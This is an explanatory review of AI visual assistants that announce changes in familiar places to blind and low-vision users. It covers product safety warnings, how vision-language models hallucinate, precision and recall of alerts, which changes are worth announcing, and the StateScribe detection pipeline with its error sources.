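# Change notifications for blind and low-vision people: accuracy, false alarms and user trust

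## Visual assistants for blind people and what a change notification is

A visual assistant is a phone app or a pair of camera glasses that describes the surroundings aloud to someone who cannot see them well. Nearly all visual assistants speak only when asked a question. A few newer ones also speak unasked when something in a place has changed, such as a barrier across the pavement, a chair in a new spot, or a higher price on a shelf. A change notification is either this kind of announcement or an alert that the user requested in advance, for example by saying "tell me when the bus comes".

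Blind and low-vision (BLV) users have either no sight or too little for many visual tasks, even with glasses. *StateScribe* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 33 BLV people, 16 blind and 17 with low vision, about changes in familiar places. Most found out about changes by bumping into something, but a few of those with low vision could spot a change at home if the light was good. The same announcement can therefore be redundant for one user and the only warning another gets.

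Blind people still depend on ways of noticing obstacles that long predate visual assistants. They sweep the ground ahead with a white cane, follow a guide dog around obstacles, or listen for traffic to stop. Each method misses some hazards. *Sonar Glasses* (McBride, 2016) lists branches, signs and open doors among the overhanging hazards that a cane misses. Electronic travel aids, which sense obstacles and respond with a vibration or a sound, detect some of the hazards that the other methods miss, but people use them in addition to a cane or dog. Many of Chang and colleagues' respondents don't carry a cane at home, so they have fewer aids to help them notice a chair that a housemate has moved.

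Family, shop staff, passers-by and, increasingly, strangers on video calls provide much of the other visual help that blind and low-vision (BLV) people use. Be My Eyes (2026), the largest of the video services, reports more than 1 million BLV users and over 10 million volunteers. The volunteers look through the user's camera and read labels, help with devices or talk users through unfamiliar places.

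### From photo descriptions to unprompted speech

The first AI tools to reach many blind people described photographs. Microsoft released Seeing AI, a free iPhone app, in 2017. *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store* still listed the function that describes a whole scene as "experimental". In 2023, these tools began using generative models. Be My Eyes publicly released a feature that describes pictures the user takes, which more than 19,000 blind and low-vision testers had helped to shape (*Announcing ‘Be My AI’*). Later that year, Seeing AI also offered much longer generated descriptions, according to *Seeing AI app launches on Android*.

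Live video followed in December 2024. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *OpenAI* that he showed ChatGPT some chickens over live video and told it their names, and that it identified each bird later in the same conversation. Meta added a similar "live AI" to its Ray-Ban glasses that month and promised that it would eventually "give useful suggestions before you even ask", according to MacRumors' *Meta's Smart Glasses Gain Live AI and Live Translation* (2024). Google added camera sharing to Gemini Live on Android phones in spring 2025, as Sheth (2025) announced in *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*.

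Some apps now talk almost continuously. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, report on ScribeMe, which a blind 20-year-old from Cairo developed. On safari in Kenya, his sister, who is also blind, used the app on Meta glasses and heard a running commentary on the animals, how far away they were and what they were doing. The commentary is unprompted, but it is not a change notification, which requires comparing what is in front of the camera with what was there before. StateScribe, which Chang and colleagues built, is the fullest research example of a system that makes this comparison.

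### What the products offer in late 2026

Seeing AI, Be My Eyes, Gemini Live, ChatGPT and Meta's glasses mainly answer requests, and none of their makers lists change notifications as a feature.

Microsoft's *Seeing AI* page advertises reading, photo descriptions and product identification. The app's store listing, reproduced in ClickYourApp's *Seeing AI*, also describes a tone that follows the brightness of the surroundings, so a user could at least hear a lamp go on. Be My Eyes' AI feature accepts still pictures but not video, according to the company's *Using Be My AI*. Gemini Live, by contrast, can hold a conversation over live video. *September Android Drop* (Kay, 2026) introduced a "Guided vision" mode for it that helps blind and low-vision users aim the camera and reads things like the fine print on a food label.

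According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page, ChatGPT supports live video only in its older Advanced voice mode, which OpenAI will retire on December 11, 2026. The replacement, Live, accepts still images but not video. On Meta's glasses, the camera and microphone stay on throughout a live AI session, but every example in Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses* is a question from the wearer. Meta's *Everyday uses for AI glasses* mentions "contextual assistance" such as timely reminders, but these are quite different from announcing that a chair has moved.

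The makers differ more in what they tell users about safety. Google gives the bluntest warning, telling users of Guided vision, "Don’t use it for navigation or obstacle detection." Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* forbid using the service to cross a street, whether with a volunteer or an AI, or as a replacement for a cane, human guide or guide dog. The company also tells people not to scan medicines with Be My AI. OpenAI gives only a general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Microsoft's Seeing AI page has no safety statement. Meta goes furthest in the other direction, promising "Confidence in every step" and help to "navigate" in *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision*, with no comparable warning.

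Users do not always stay inside these limits. *AI smart glasses give blind users new independence*, published by Digital Watch, describes Emilee Schevers, who relies on Meta's glasses to confirm traffic signals before crossing the road. The glasses' walking directions are no safeguard, because Vision Australia explains that they come from the phone's GPS, which cannot detect a barrier put up that morning. Trained human helpers are more cautious. Mobility specialists at Guide Dogs NSW, an Australian charity, assist clients remotely but stop talking while a client crosses a road, to avoid distracting them.

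A blind pedestrian would want to hear "There is a new barrier ahead," but this notification is also obstacle detection, which Google tells its users not to attempt. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news summary of an article in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, reports that the major commercial systems do not interrupt other speech to put hazards first and do not indicate how reliable each output is. A maker adding change notifications would have to build both hazard interruptions and reliability cues.

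### How a vision-language model turns an image into words

Behind most of these tools is a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In the usual design, one part of it, the image encoder, cuts the picture into small squares and converts them into lists of numbers that summarise what is in them. A language model receives those numbers along with the user's question and writes the answer one word at a time (strictly, one word fragment at a time). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and an answer made of the words $w_1$ to $w_n$:

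$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid I,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid I,q,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, where each word's probability depends on the picture, the question and the words before it. The model produces these words one at a time, which is why a longer description takes longer to arrive, a delay that Be My Eyes tells its users about.

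The same procedure can produce a false statement in perfect English. During training, the model learns which words tend to go with which pictures and which words tend to follow one another. If a shelf label is sharp, the picture determines the answer. If the label is blurred, the picture makes one digit barely more likely than another, and the answer depends mostly on common word patterns. Prices often end in 99, so the output may well be "4.99". It has the same grammar and tone as a correct reading, and nothing in the basic procedure marks it as a guess. Developers can train a model to report that it cannot read the label, but the model has to generate that report like any other text, and at the right moment.

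Researchers call such errors hallucinations, which Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, define as "factually incorrect or inconsistent generated content". One of their test questions asked what was written on a parcel in a video that did not contain enough information to tell. The model answered "Amazon", a reasonable guess about parcels in general but not based on the one in the video. The twelve models they tested are old and current ones are much better, so the example is a poor guide to today's error rate. Errors are still hard for users to detect, however. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), who interviewed 19 BLV users for *More Than Just Access*, point out that a wrong answer can be given with the same confidence as a right one, and that the user often cannot check it.

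### Three kinds of notification

Some notifications describe a change since an earlier visit. One of Chang and colleagues' examples is "The bakery on your right now shows a 'CLOSED' sign", when it was open at this time last week. To produce this, a system needs a stored record of the place and a way to recognise that the user has returned. Most current products track what the camera shows within one session, as ChatGPT did with the chickens, but keep no lasting record of where things are in a room or street. A Google feature that Kay announced in September 2026 comes a little closer. It lets people tell Gemini where they put a passport or spare key and ask for the location later. But the record holds only what the user reported, so if someone else moves the passport, the record is wrong and the user isn't notified.

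Some notifications report a change as it happens, such as a cyclist turning into the path, a door opening or a bus pulling in. Detecting these changes takes very little memory, perhaps a few seconds' worth, but the camera has to be running and pointing the right way. The announcement also has to come quickly, because even a correct report that a bus is at the stop is useless once the doors have closed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their design may handle fast motion poorly.

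With an **alert requested in advance**, the user names the event and the system watches for it. The system avoids the hard problem of guessing what is worth announcing, but detecting and reporting the event is still easy to get wrong. In December 2024 a user named Falco, writing in the thread *Our dreams have come true* (2024) on the blind users' forum AppleVis, asked Google's new video tool to report when a person appeared in front of the camera, then walked into the frame. The tool did not react. Five months later another user, Saqib, reported in *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close* (2025) that Gemini would keep describing the view if asked to, but doubted that it could pick out certain obstacles during a walk. These are single anecdotes about models that Google has since replaced. Falco's test is still a good one because Falco knew that a person was in the frame, which someone waiting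 at a bus stop would not know.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silence

Either something changed or it did not, and either the system announced a change or it stayed silent. That gives four outcomes. Suppose a system checks 1,000 objects along someone's usual routes over a month, and 50 of them have really changed (all the numbers are invented):

| | The object had changed | The object had not changed | Total |
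|---|---|---|---|
| **System announced a change** | 40 hits | 20 false alarms | 60 |
| **System stayed silent** | 10 misses | 930 correct silences | 940 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of announcements that are correct, here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real changes that the system announced, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. False alarms lower precision and misses lower recall, so a system can do well on one and badly on the other. If this system announced a change only when the evidence was very strong, it might make 25 correct announcements and raise 2 false alarms in the month. Its precision would rise to 93% and its recall would drop to 50%.

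Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 judgements that were right, is 97% here, but a phone that never sent a notification would score 95%, because 950 of the objects never changed. The number of correct silences also depends on an arbitrary choice about what to count as an object, such as whether a shelf is one object or two hundred. Precision and recall both leave out correct silences.

Blind users already encounter both types of error in ordinary descriptions. In a survey of 106 visually impaired people by Karamolegkou and colleagues, respondents complained of AI tools that mistook shadows for obstacles and of tools that failed to recognise hazards. In a change notifier, mistaking a shadow for an obstacle would be a false alarm, and failing to recognise a hazard would be a miss.

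### What the listener can check

Users experience these two errors very differently. When the system announces a change, the user knows what to check and can sometimes check it. If it reports a box in the hallway, the user can feel for the box with a cane or a foot. If it reports a new price, the user can ask a shop assistant. Checking isn't always possible, since the construction site may be across the road or the bus may have left, and it always takes time or someone's help.

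When an assistant is silent, the user can't tell whether nothing changed, the model overlooked a barrier, the barrier was outside the frame, or the camera was off. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* explains that the camera turns off when the phone's screen locks, although the conversation can continue if the user has allowed that, and that the camera does not come back on by itself after unlocking. Dey and colleagues recommend that tools announce aloud when a process has failed. This would alert the user that the camera is off, but not that the model overlooked a barrier, because the system has not registered any failure in that case.

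Over time, a user who checks announcements will get a fair idea of the system's precision, because they can catch the 20 false alarms in the table. To judge recall, they would have to know about the 10 changes the system didn't announce. They will discover a few of these through a collision or a surprise at the till, but will never learn of the others. A system that makes few announcements and misses half of all changes may therefore feel more dependable than one that makes many and catches nearly every change.

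Compliance is acting on an announcement, and reliance is taking silence to mean that nothing has changed. False alarms give users a reason to comply less. Misses should make them rely less, but only once someone discovers the misses. The person best placed to do that is someone who knows what really changed, such as a researcher who moved a chair.

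## Choosing which changes to announce

Many details of a street or shop change between two visits, such as which cars are parked, where the shadows fall and how many tins are on a shelf. A system that announced every change would be accurate but too disruptive to use, so its designer has to decide which changes are worth an interruption. Speech takes attention, and outdoors it also masks sounds that the listener needs. A change is worth announcing if the listener doesn't already know about it, cares about it, and can still act on it.

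### Changes that people discover too late

The best evidence on which changes matter comes from the 33 BLV people whom Chang and colleagues surveyed about commuting, grocery shopping and home. This is how many of them mentioned each kind of change:

| Place | Change | Respondents (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Commute | Temporary barriers near construction sites | 28 |
| Home | Clutter and other temporary obstacles | 26 |
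| Shop | Products in a new place | 24 |
| Commute | Snowbanks, flooding and similar natural changes | 23 |
| Shop | Rearranged aisles | 21 |
| Shop | New prices and sale signs | 19 |
| Home | Blocked pathways | 16 |
| Home | Rearranged furniture | 11 |
| Home | Seasonal decorations | 9 |
| Commute | Missing or hidden landmarks | 7 |

One respondent bumped into a metal shelter at a bus stop that used to have only a bench. Another fell at home because of a chair left in the way. The harm was smaller in shops, where one shopper "defaulted to the old price" and another found canned food where the chips used to be and had to look for help.

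The counts alone are a poor guide to priority, because they show how many people had met a kind of change but not how often they met it or how badly it hurt them. Missing landmarks got only 7 mentions, yet someone who turns left at a particular sign can get lost without it. *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024) allows for this in its labelling of videos of blind pedestrians. An object counts as relevant if it tripped someone or changed their course, but also if it gave useful feedback, such as a distinctive sound or feel under the cane.

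Chang and colleagues sort changes into three groups. In an object-level change, something has appeared (a construction barrier), disappeared (a sign), or been replaced (a bench by a shelter). In a spatial change, an object has moved (a product to another shelf) or the layout has changed (rearranged aisles). In an attribute change, the same object is in the same place but its state has changed (a product has a new price, or a lamp is now on).

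These groups help a developer list what the system has to detect, but not decide which changes it should announce. A sign that changes from "Detour" to "Road Closed" and a new advertisement on a screen are both attribute changes, though only the sign change affects the walk.

Chang and colleagues also instruct StateScribe's vision-language model to ignore shadows, reflections, people, slight movements and changes in quantity, and to return at most three changes per comparison. Most of this is sensible, but two of the exclusions can omit changes that users need or want to know about. A dining chair pushed back half a metre has moved only slightly but can still trip a person. The instructions make an exception for large furniture that has clearly moved, but this may not cover the chair. One participant in their user study, a mental health counsellor, wanted to hear how a person's clothes or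 expression had changed, which a system that ignores people can't report.

### Near enough to act

It can be too early to mention a change even when the change matters. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit timing rules. It is a collection of 761 videos for testing whether AI models can assist visually impaired people, including by warning them at the right moment. Visually impaired people recorded or shared 530 of the videos.

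Some events need an alert as soon as they begin, such as a hand covering the camera, the camera pointing at the sky, or the user drifting off the intended path or out of a crosswalk. The camera problems are particularly urgent for a change notifier because, while the view is blocked or misdirected, a lack of alerts doesn't show that nothing has changed.

For most other events, the alert should wait until the user is near enough to act. A green light seen from far away may be red by the time the user gets there. Liu and colleagues define a zone that extends about 1.5 to 2 metres ahead of the user and 50 centimetres to each side. In one of their street scenes, a woman with an umbrella steps into this zone, so the user should be alerted at once. An alert about bollards at the far end of a crosswalk can wait until the user approaches them. Cyclists and cars whose paths won't cross the user's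 don't need to be announced, however visible they are. Something outside the zone should trigger an alert only if it is heading for the user.

Each event therefore has a window that opens when a warning first makes sense and closes when the user can no longer avoid the obstacle or the obstacle has gone.

Two metres seems too short for many of the changes in the survey. At a slow walk of one metre per second, it gives the user two seconds, and StateScribe takes 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average to process a camera frame before it starts speaking. If a barrier closes the whole pavement, the user needs to know much earlier, at the last place where they could cross the road. Liu and colleagues derived their tasks from watching videos and reading viewers' comments, and they don't report testing the distances with blind pedestrians, so a developer should treat the numbers as a starting point.

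The rules also don't account for what the user already knows. They trigger an alert for a staircase every time, even for someone who climbs it daily. A change notifier should alert that person to a bucket on the third step, but not to the staircase itself.

### One object at a time

Blind pedestrians use ambient sound to keep their bearings and notice hazards, and a voice describing a parked car can mask the sound of an approaching one. This is the main reason *InSight* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an iPhone navigation app, limits what it announces. The user wears the phone on the chest and hears the speech through bone conduction headphones, which leave both ears open.

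Each InSight announcement names one object with its distance and direction, such as "bicycle in two meters at eleven o'clock". The app picks the nearest object that belongs to a category on the user's priority list. Zheng and colleagues argue that the nearest object requires action first. The app speaks every three seconds unless the user sets a different interval. They made the announcements automatic because asking a question means stopping and handling the phone, and people in an unfamiliar place don't know what to ask about.

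Announcing the nearest things first is only a rough way to put the most urgent first. A car turning across the user's path five metres ahead is more urgent than a parked bicycle one metre to the side. VIABench's exception for things heading towards the user handles this case better.

A priority list also depends on what the detector can recognise. InSight's default list has six kinds of road user, from pedestrians to trucks, plus traffic lights. The app gives only the location of traffic lights, so that the decision to cross stays with the user. The blind man who helped to design the app had bumped into an e-scooter that his cane missed, and said he feared carelessly parked e-scooters most. Yet the default mode recognises 80 fixed categories, which include neither e-scooters nor construction barriers. Users can add these in the online mode, but that mode processes only about one camera frame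 every three seconds.

The evidence for these particular rules is thin. Five people answered a questionnaire before the design began, and most wanted automatic announcements only for important objects. Zheng and colleagues then had 21 visually impaired people compare InSight with Apple Maps, and InSight did better. But nobody tried a version that announced two objects at a time or chose them differently.

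Other designs save speech in other ways. The walking assistant in *Less Redundancy* (2025) estimates how dangerous the scene is from the current and preceding frames, and runs its language model only when the danger is high. This suits walking, but it would not announce a harmless change such as a new price. Participants in *SceneScout* (2025), a study of street descriptions for blind people, suggested very short descriptions of critical details while they are moving and longer ones on request when they stop. StateScribe gives priority to answers to the user's questions, then to changes, then to general descriptions of the scene.

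### Tools that blind people built for themselves

In *Bespoke Visual Assistance*, Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues (2026) let five blind and low-vision people create the camera tools they wanted. The participants described each tool in ordinary language, and a coding agent wrote the software. Over two months and 68 rounds of work, they produced 37 tools, including a bus stop detector, a stain finder and a tool for spotting the right Uber.

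People define useful output narrowly in their instructions. One man told his kitchen scale reader to "only read the number" and the unit, not the button names. A woman built a tool to separate relevant letters from junk mail. She could already do this with Be My AI, but only one photo at a time.

Another man wanted something close to a change notifier. He asked for his phone to vibrate while he watched videos whenever there was something visual that he "might be missing without even knowing it". The system had to guess what would interest him, and after several revisions he dropped the idea. He asked instead for descriptions of speakers' hand gestures, which became his most successful tool. This single case suggests that naming a kind of event works better than asking for anything interesting. The same man also built a tool to check for dirt and obstacles while vacuuming, but found that feeling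 the floor was faster than aiming a camera and waiting.

Few of the 37 tools were designed to report changes, but this is weak evidence about demand, because the software discarded every image after processing it and left tools with no earlier image for comparison. This hampered one woman's attempt to build a guide that would keep her walking straight by comparing each view with a starting photo. All five participants were comfortable with software development and co-authored the study, so other blind and low-vision people may well want different things.

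### True but useless

In the user study by Chang and colleagues, one participant wanted StateScribe to leave out announcements like "A chair appeared in front of you" when he had already found the chair with his cane. Because the chair was new, the announcement counts as correct and raises the system's precision, even though he didn't need it.

Repetition has the same effect. When Chang and colleagues ran StateScribe on recorded visits, 361 of its 444 outputs (81%) were correct, but 126 of those were repeats, so only 235 (53%) were both correct and new. Even a new report can be redundant if the listener caused the change, for example by putting a box on the floor. Nine survey respondents said they caused some of the changes at home themselves.

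Participants in a diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), wanted an assistant to be "extra eyes" that fill gaps without replacing their other senses. The gaps differ from person to person. *StreetNav* (2023) tested a system that uses street cameras to guide blind pedestrians. On average, participants felt more aware of obstacles with it than with BlindSquare, an existing navigation app, but those who trusted their cane or guide dog to avoid obstacles found the extra information unnecessary.

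It might be better to announce only the obstacles that a person's other aids will miss than to announce every obstacle. A cane misses overhanging branches, for example, and participants in *Identifying Crucial Objects in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (2024) reported frequent injuries from them. A system could stay silent about a chair within the cane's reach and still announce a branch at the same distance. At home, where many people put the cane away, the chair would be worth announcing too.

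Users' interests also differ. One StateScribe user wanted descriptions "narrowly focused if only interested in chips". Systems can let people choose, as *NavSight in the Wild* (2026) does for low-vision users, who pick what their phone should highlight from 21 categories such as kerbs, poles and bicycles. But fixed settings won't always fit. In *Say It My Way* (2026), a blind participant liked having more information when looking for an exit in the lab, but preferences shifted when people had to find things in a hurry. All the participants in *WanderGuide* (2025), who explored a building with a robot guide, said the right amount of detail depends on the situation.

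The stronger objection to filters is that people can't ask for alerts about changes they don't expect. Someone may not think to ask about bus shelters, for example, until they walk into one. Participants in *NaviNote* (2026), which lets people attach spoken notes to places, pointed out that information which seems irrelevant may turn out to be useful, but they also wanted filters. Their compromise was to play certain notes automatically, above all those about safety, and let users filter the rest. A change notifier can do the same by announcing hazards by default and other changes only if the user has shown an interest. It should still store the changes it doesn't announce, so that it can answer questions like "What changed since my last visit?"

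### Ten changes on one route

Suppose a blind woman walks from her flat to the supermarket where she shops every week. She uses a cane outdoors but not at home, turns left at a particular bench, and needs coffee. Some of the decisions about what to announce to her are debatable, and someone with enough sight to spot the barrier, or with no interest in coffee, would need a different table.

| Decision | Change | Reason |
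|---|---|---|
| **Announce now** | A housemate has left a box in the hallway | It is three steps away and she has no cane in her hand |
| **Announce now** | A cyclist turns into her path | Their paths will cross within seconds |
| **Announce on approach** | A construction barrier closes the pavement | She needs to know before the last safe place to cross, well before she reaches the barrier |
| **Announce on approach** | A branch has sagged to head height | Her cane will pass underneath it |
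| **Announce on approach** | The bench where she turns left has gone | She could walk past the turning |
| **Announce on approach** | The price of her usual coffee has risen | She can still choose another brand at the shelf |
| **Answer only if asked** | The bakery is closed today | She isn't going there, but might wonder |
| **Answer only if asked** | The crisps have moved to another aisle | They aren't on her list this week |
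| **Ignore** | A café chair now stands on the pavement | Her cane has already touched it |
| **Ignore** | The shelf holds two fewer tins of soup | There is plenty left, and the number makes no difference to her |

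## How systems detect changes and where errors come from

To announce that a bench has gone, a system has to compare the current view with an earlier one. This is hard because two pictures of the same unchanged street differ almost everywhere when the user stands a little further left, holds the phone lower and arrives in different light on the second visit. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 350 pairs of videos to test change detection. Their paper, *SceneDiff*, lists shifts in viewpoint, changes in lighting and objects that block one another as common reasons why unchanged objects look changed.

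StateScribe, the research system described above, first looks for an earlier picture taken from nearly the same position and only then uses a vision-language model (VLM) to compare it with the current one.

### Finding an earlier view

The user first selects the saved visit for the place. The phone, an iPhone 17 Pro, then matches the shape of its surroundings to that visit, so that old and new positions share one set of coordinates. If the match fails, the system cannot compare the two visits.

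Once the positions match, the phone sends one frame per second to a computer. Each frame contains a colour picture, the camera's position and direction, and a depth map, which gives the distance to each visible point. The distances come from LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser light. The computer discards unreliable depth readings and stores the rest.

For every new frame, the software looks for stored frames that the camera took within 1.5 metres and 40 degrees of its current position and direction. Two such frames may still show mostly different things, so the software also calculates how much of the scene they share. The depth map lets it place each pixel of the earlier frame as a point in space and work out where that point would land in the current frame. The share of points that land inside the current picture is the first coverage ratio, $a$. The same calculation in reverse gives the second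 ratio, $b$. The overlap score $S$ is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Suppose the earlier frame has 10,000 usable points and 8,000 of them land inside the current picture, a ratio of 0.8. The current frame has 12,000 points and 6,000 of them land inside the earlier picture, a ratio of 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

$$S=\frac{2\times0.8\times0.5}{0.8+0.5}=\frac{0.8}{1.3}\approx0.62$$

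An ordinary average would give 0.65, almost the same as the harmonic mean. The two differ much more when one ratio is much smaller than the other. Suppose the earlier frame shows a whole supermarket shelf and the user now holds the phone close to one packet. Everything in the current frame also appears in the earlier one (1.0), but only a tenth of the earlier frame appears in the current one (0.1). The ordinary average is 0.55 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. The low score is more useful because the packet fills so little of the earlier frame that its price may be illegible there.

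The software then groups the passing frames by time. A group needs at least two frames, so a view that the camera caught only once can't serve as a reference. The software drops any group whose changes it has already announced, takes the latest remaining group, and picks the frame in it with the highest overlap score. Dropping those groups should prevent repetition but often doesn't, as there were 126 repeats in the recorded visits.

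### Comparing the two frames

The VLM, Gemini 3 Flash, receives both frames and lists the objects that have appeared, disappeared or changed. For each one it gives a description, a confidence rating and a tight box around the object. Chang and colleagues wrote in the prompt for this step that "A false positive is 100x worse than a miss" and that an empty list is the right answer whenever there is real ambiguity. The 100 doesn't enter any calculation, so a developer would have to experiment to find out how much it changes the output.

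The software then checks each box against a visibility mask, the part of the current picture where points from the earlier frame land. The system has no earlier view of anything outside the mask, so it rejects a change if less than 45% of its box lies inside. In one office scene, this ruled out a tablet stand, a book, a pair of headphones and a stapler.

The software stores the remaining changes in an object history, which keeps dated snapshots of each object. It adds a change to an existing object's record if the two look similar and their boxes overlap by at least 8% of their combined volume. This threshold is low to allow for errors in the depth readings. For example, two boxes 40 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres out of line still meet it, because they share 10 of the 70 centimetres they cover together, or 14%.

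Finally, another VLM call turns the new entries into speech. If a chair disappears from one place and appears in another, the model can describe this as a single move. It is prompted to mention only changes in the entries it receives and, if there are none, to avoid words like "now" or "no longer". This is sensible because the model could otherwise introduce a false change while writing the sentence, even after a correct comparison.

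### How well VLMs spot differences

The comparison step depends on a skill at which VLMs are surprisingly uneven. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSpot*, gave 13 models pairs of web page screenshots and asked for the differences. In 3,900 pairs, one element had changed in colour, spacing, wording or some other property. The other 500 pairs were identical. These are some of the results:

| Model | Reported a difference between identical screenshots | Found the real difference |
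|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.4% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 34.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.8% | 36.4% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 24.2% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 0.0% | 5.1% |

The last model never reported a false difference, but only because it reported almost nothing, much like the phone that never sends a notification.

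StateScribe uses Gemini 3 Flash. A system that compared one pair of frames every second would make 600 comparisons in ten minutes. At an error rate of 8.6%, it would report about 50 false differences, compared with two or three at 0.4%. StateScribe produces far fewer than 50, probably because of its cautious prompt and its filters. These estimates are only a rough guide, because errors on successive frames are unlikely to be independent and a camera never produces two identical pictures of a street.

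The low detection rates matter less because many of the differences were tiny, such as slightly wider gaps between letters, and nobody needs a notification about those. Changed wording is closer to a new price or a changed sign, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, found 70.3% of wording changes. Larger changes of the same kind were easier to find, but across different kinds of change, the number of altered pixels hardly predicted which ones the models found. A model that notices a missing chair may therefore miss a new price, so developers should test the two separately.

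*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) uses 1,756 multiple-choice questions, each about two pictures that differ. One of the four options is always "no difference", which is always wrong, so the test measures missed changes but not false alarms. Three small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) chose "no difference" on 51.3% to 80.9% of the questions about lighting, overall colour, noise and texture.

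That isn't such a bad result for a change notifier, since StateScribe's prompt tells the model to ignore lighting anyway. More importantly, the same small models correctly answered only 52.5% to 70.6% of the questions about changes such as moved objects, missing objects and changed text, even with the correct answer among the options. This matters because a system that runs on the phone without a connection would need a small model.

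Large models weren't consistently better. On the lighting, colour, noise and texture questions, Kimi K2.5 scored 88.8% and Grok 4.3 only 40.7%. Newer models have come out since both tests, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. It costs little to run a few hundred unchanged pairs through a system's model and to repeat this after every model update.

### Changes that never happened

**A system can report an object as removed when it has only left the view.** If the user turns left, a shopping cart on the right drops out of the frame. A model given only the camera frames cannot distinguish this from someone wheeling the cart away. The system can also make the opposite error, reporting an object as new when it first comes into view at the edge of the frame. StateScribe avoids many of these errors because its visibility mask limits the comparison to areas that both frames cover.

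**A previously hidden object can look new.** Suppose a bag stood behind a chair on the first visit. On the second visit, the user stands slightly to one side, the bag is visible, and StateScribe announces that a bag has appeared. The mask doesn't always prevent this, because a box needs only 45% coverage to pass, and points from the chair can land where the bag now appears in the picture.

Wu and colleagues use depth to distinguish an object that has gone from one that may only be hidden. Suppose a vase stood 2 metres from the camera. If the camera now measures 3 metres in that direction, its view extends past where the vase stood, so the vase has gone. If it measures 1 metre, something is in the way and the vase may still be behind it. Their rule therefore ignores places where the new measurement is clearly shorter than the expected one.

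The published method applies the same rule in reverse to find added objects. The bag counts as new only if the earlier camera had a clear view of the place where the bag is now. The chair blocked that view, so the rule doesn't count the bag as new. The method compares two finished recordings or pictures and looks for added, removed and moved objects, so it wouldn't catch a new price. But a live system that already measures depth could apply the same rule to each pair of frames.

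**Text cut off at the edge of the picture can cause false alarms.** StateScribe read "Wearables" on one visit and "Nearables" on another because part of the word was missing, and reported a change. The same error could easily happen with a price. If the first digit of 14.50 is outside the frame, the system would read 4.50 and report a large discount that doesn't exist. A system could compare text only when the whole label is visible in both frames.

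**A reflection can look like a change in the object.** For example, a bright patch on a dark monitor can make it look as if someone has switched it on. The prompt already includes an instruction to ignore reflections, but some are still reported as changes. A second frame from a slightly different angle would help, because a reflection shifts as the camera moves while a real change stays in place. This would delay the announcement by at least a second, which matters little for a price but a lot for an obstacle two metres ahead.

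### Changes that go unreported

Poor aim can cause a miss on either visit. If the camera doesn't point at the desk today, it can't show that the scissors have gone. If it didn't point at the desk last time, the system has no earlier view, and the mask will reject whatever the VLM reports there. When blind and low-vision participants used StateScribe, parts of the desks never entered its memory because of poor aim. The user can't know about such a gap unless the system tracks which areas it has covered and can report them.

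Objects at the edge of the view are easy to miss even when the general aim is good. In the grocery task, participants pointed the phone at the shelves, so a shopping cart in the aisle was often partly or completely out of frame, and only half of them noticed its removal. This is a safety problem because people aim at what interests them, and obstacles are often somewhere else. Participants also missed small or ambiguous changes. Four of nine missed a chair that had moved only slightly, and three of eight missed a bag of crisps next to some boxes of sparkling water.

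Systems that use a phone's LiDAR to confirm changes can miss distant ones because the sensor reaches only a few metres. Beyond that range there are no depth points, so the software can reject a real change for lack of evidence. It may therefore not confirm a "Road Closed" sign at the far end of the block until the user is close to it and has already passed the last safe place to cross.

One frame per second is too slow for some events. A cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 5 metres between frames, and a flashing light can be off each time the camera takes a picture. A higher frame rate would help, but it would require more computation and storage, and the VLM already accounts for most of StateScribe's processing time. Chang and colleagues suggest adding an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness as they occur instead of taking whole pictures at intervals. For fast traffic,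 a separate detector that needs no memory of earlier visits seems better than speeding up the same pipeline.

### Two simpler designs

Current VLMs accept long sequences of images, so a simpler system might just give the model the video and ask what has changed. Chang and colleagues tried this in two ways, on recordings with 291 real changes in an office, a simulated grocery store and a courtyard.

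In the live version, Gemini 3 Flash received one frame per second, with the earlier frames and its own earlier answers as memory. It found 70% of the changes, but 1,121 of its 1,558 outputs were wrong, so a user would have had to pick out the real changes from many false alarms. Without positions or depth, the model can't reliably tell whether an object is new or the camera has just turned towards it. In one case it reported a laptop screen that "becomes visible" on a cabinet. Because the model has to answer every few seconds, it can make this mistake again each time.

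In the other version, the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro received all the visits to a place as one long video. It produced only 82 outputs and found 17% of the changes. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model was conservative or couldn't capture everything. It had to list about a hundred changes from eleven visits in a single answer. On recordings by blind and low-vision participants, it found 45% of the changes. Chang and colleagues think the rate was higher because the participants lingered longer at each scene, but each participant's visits also contained only 12 or 13 changes, which probably made the task easier. This version also can't warn users in time, because it needs the finished recording.

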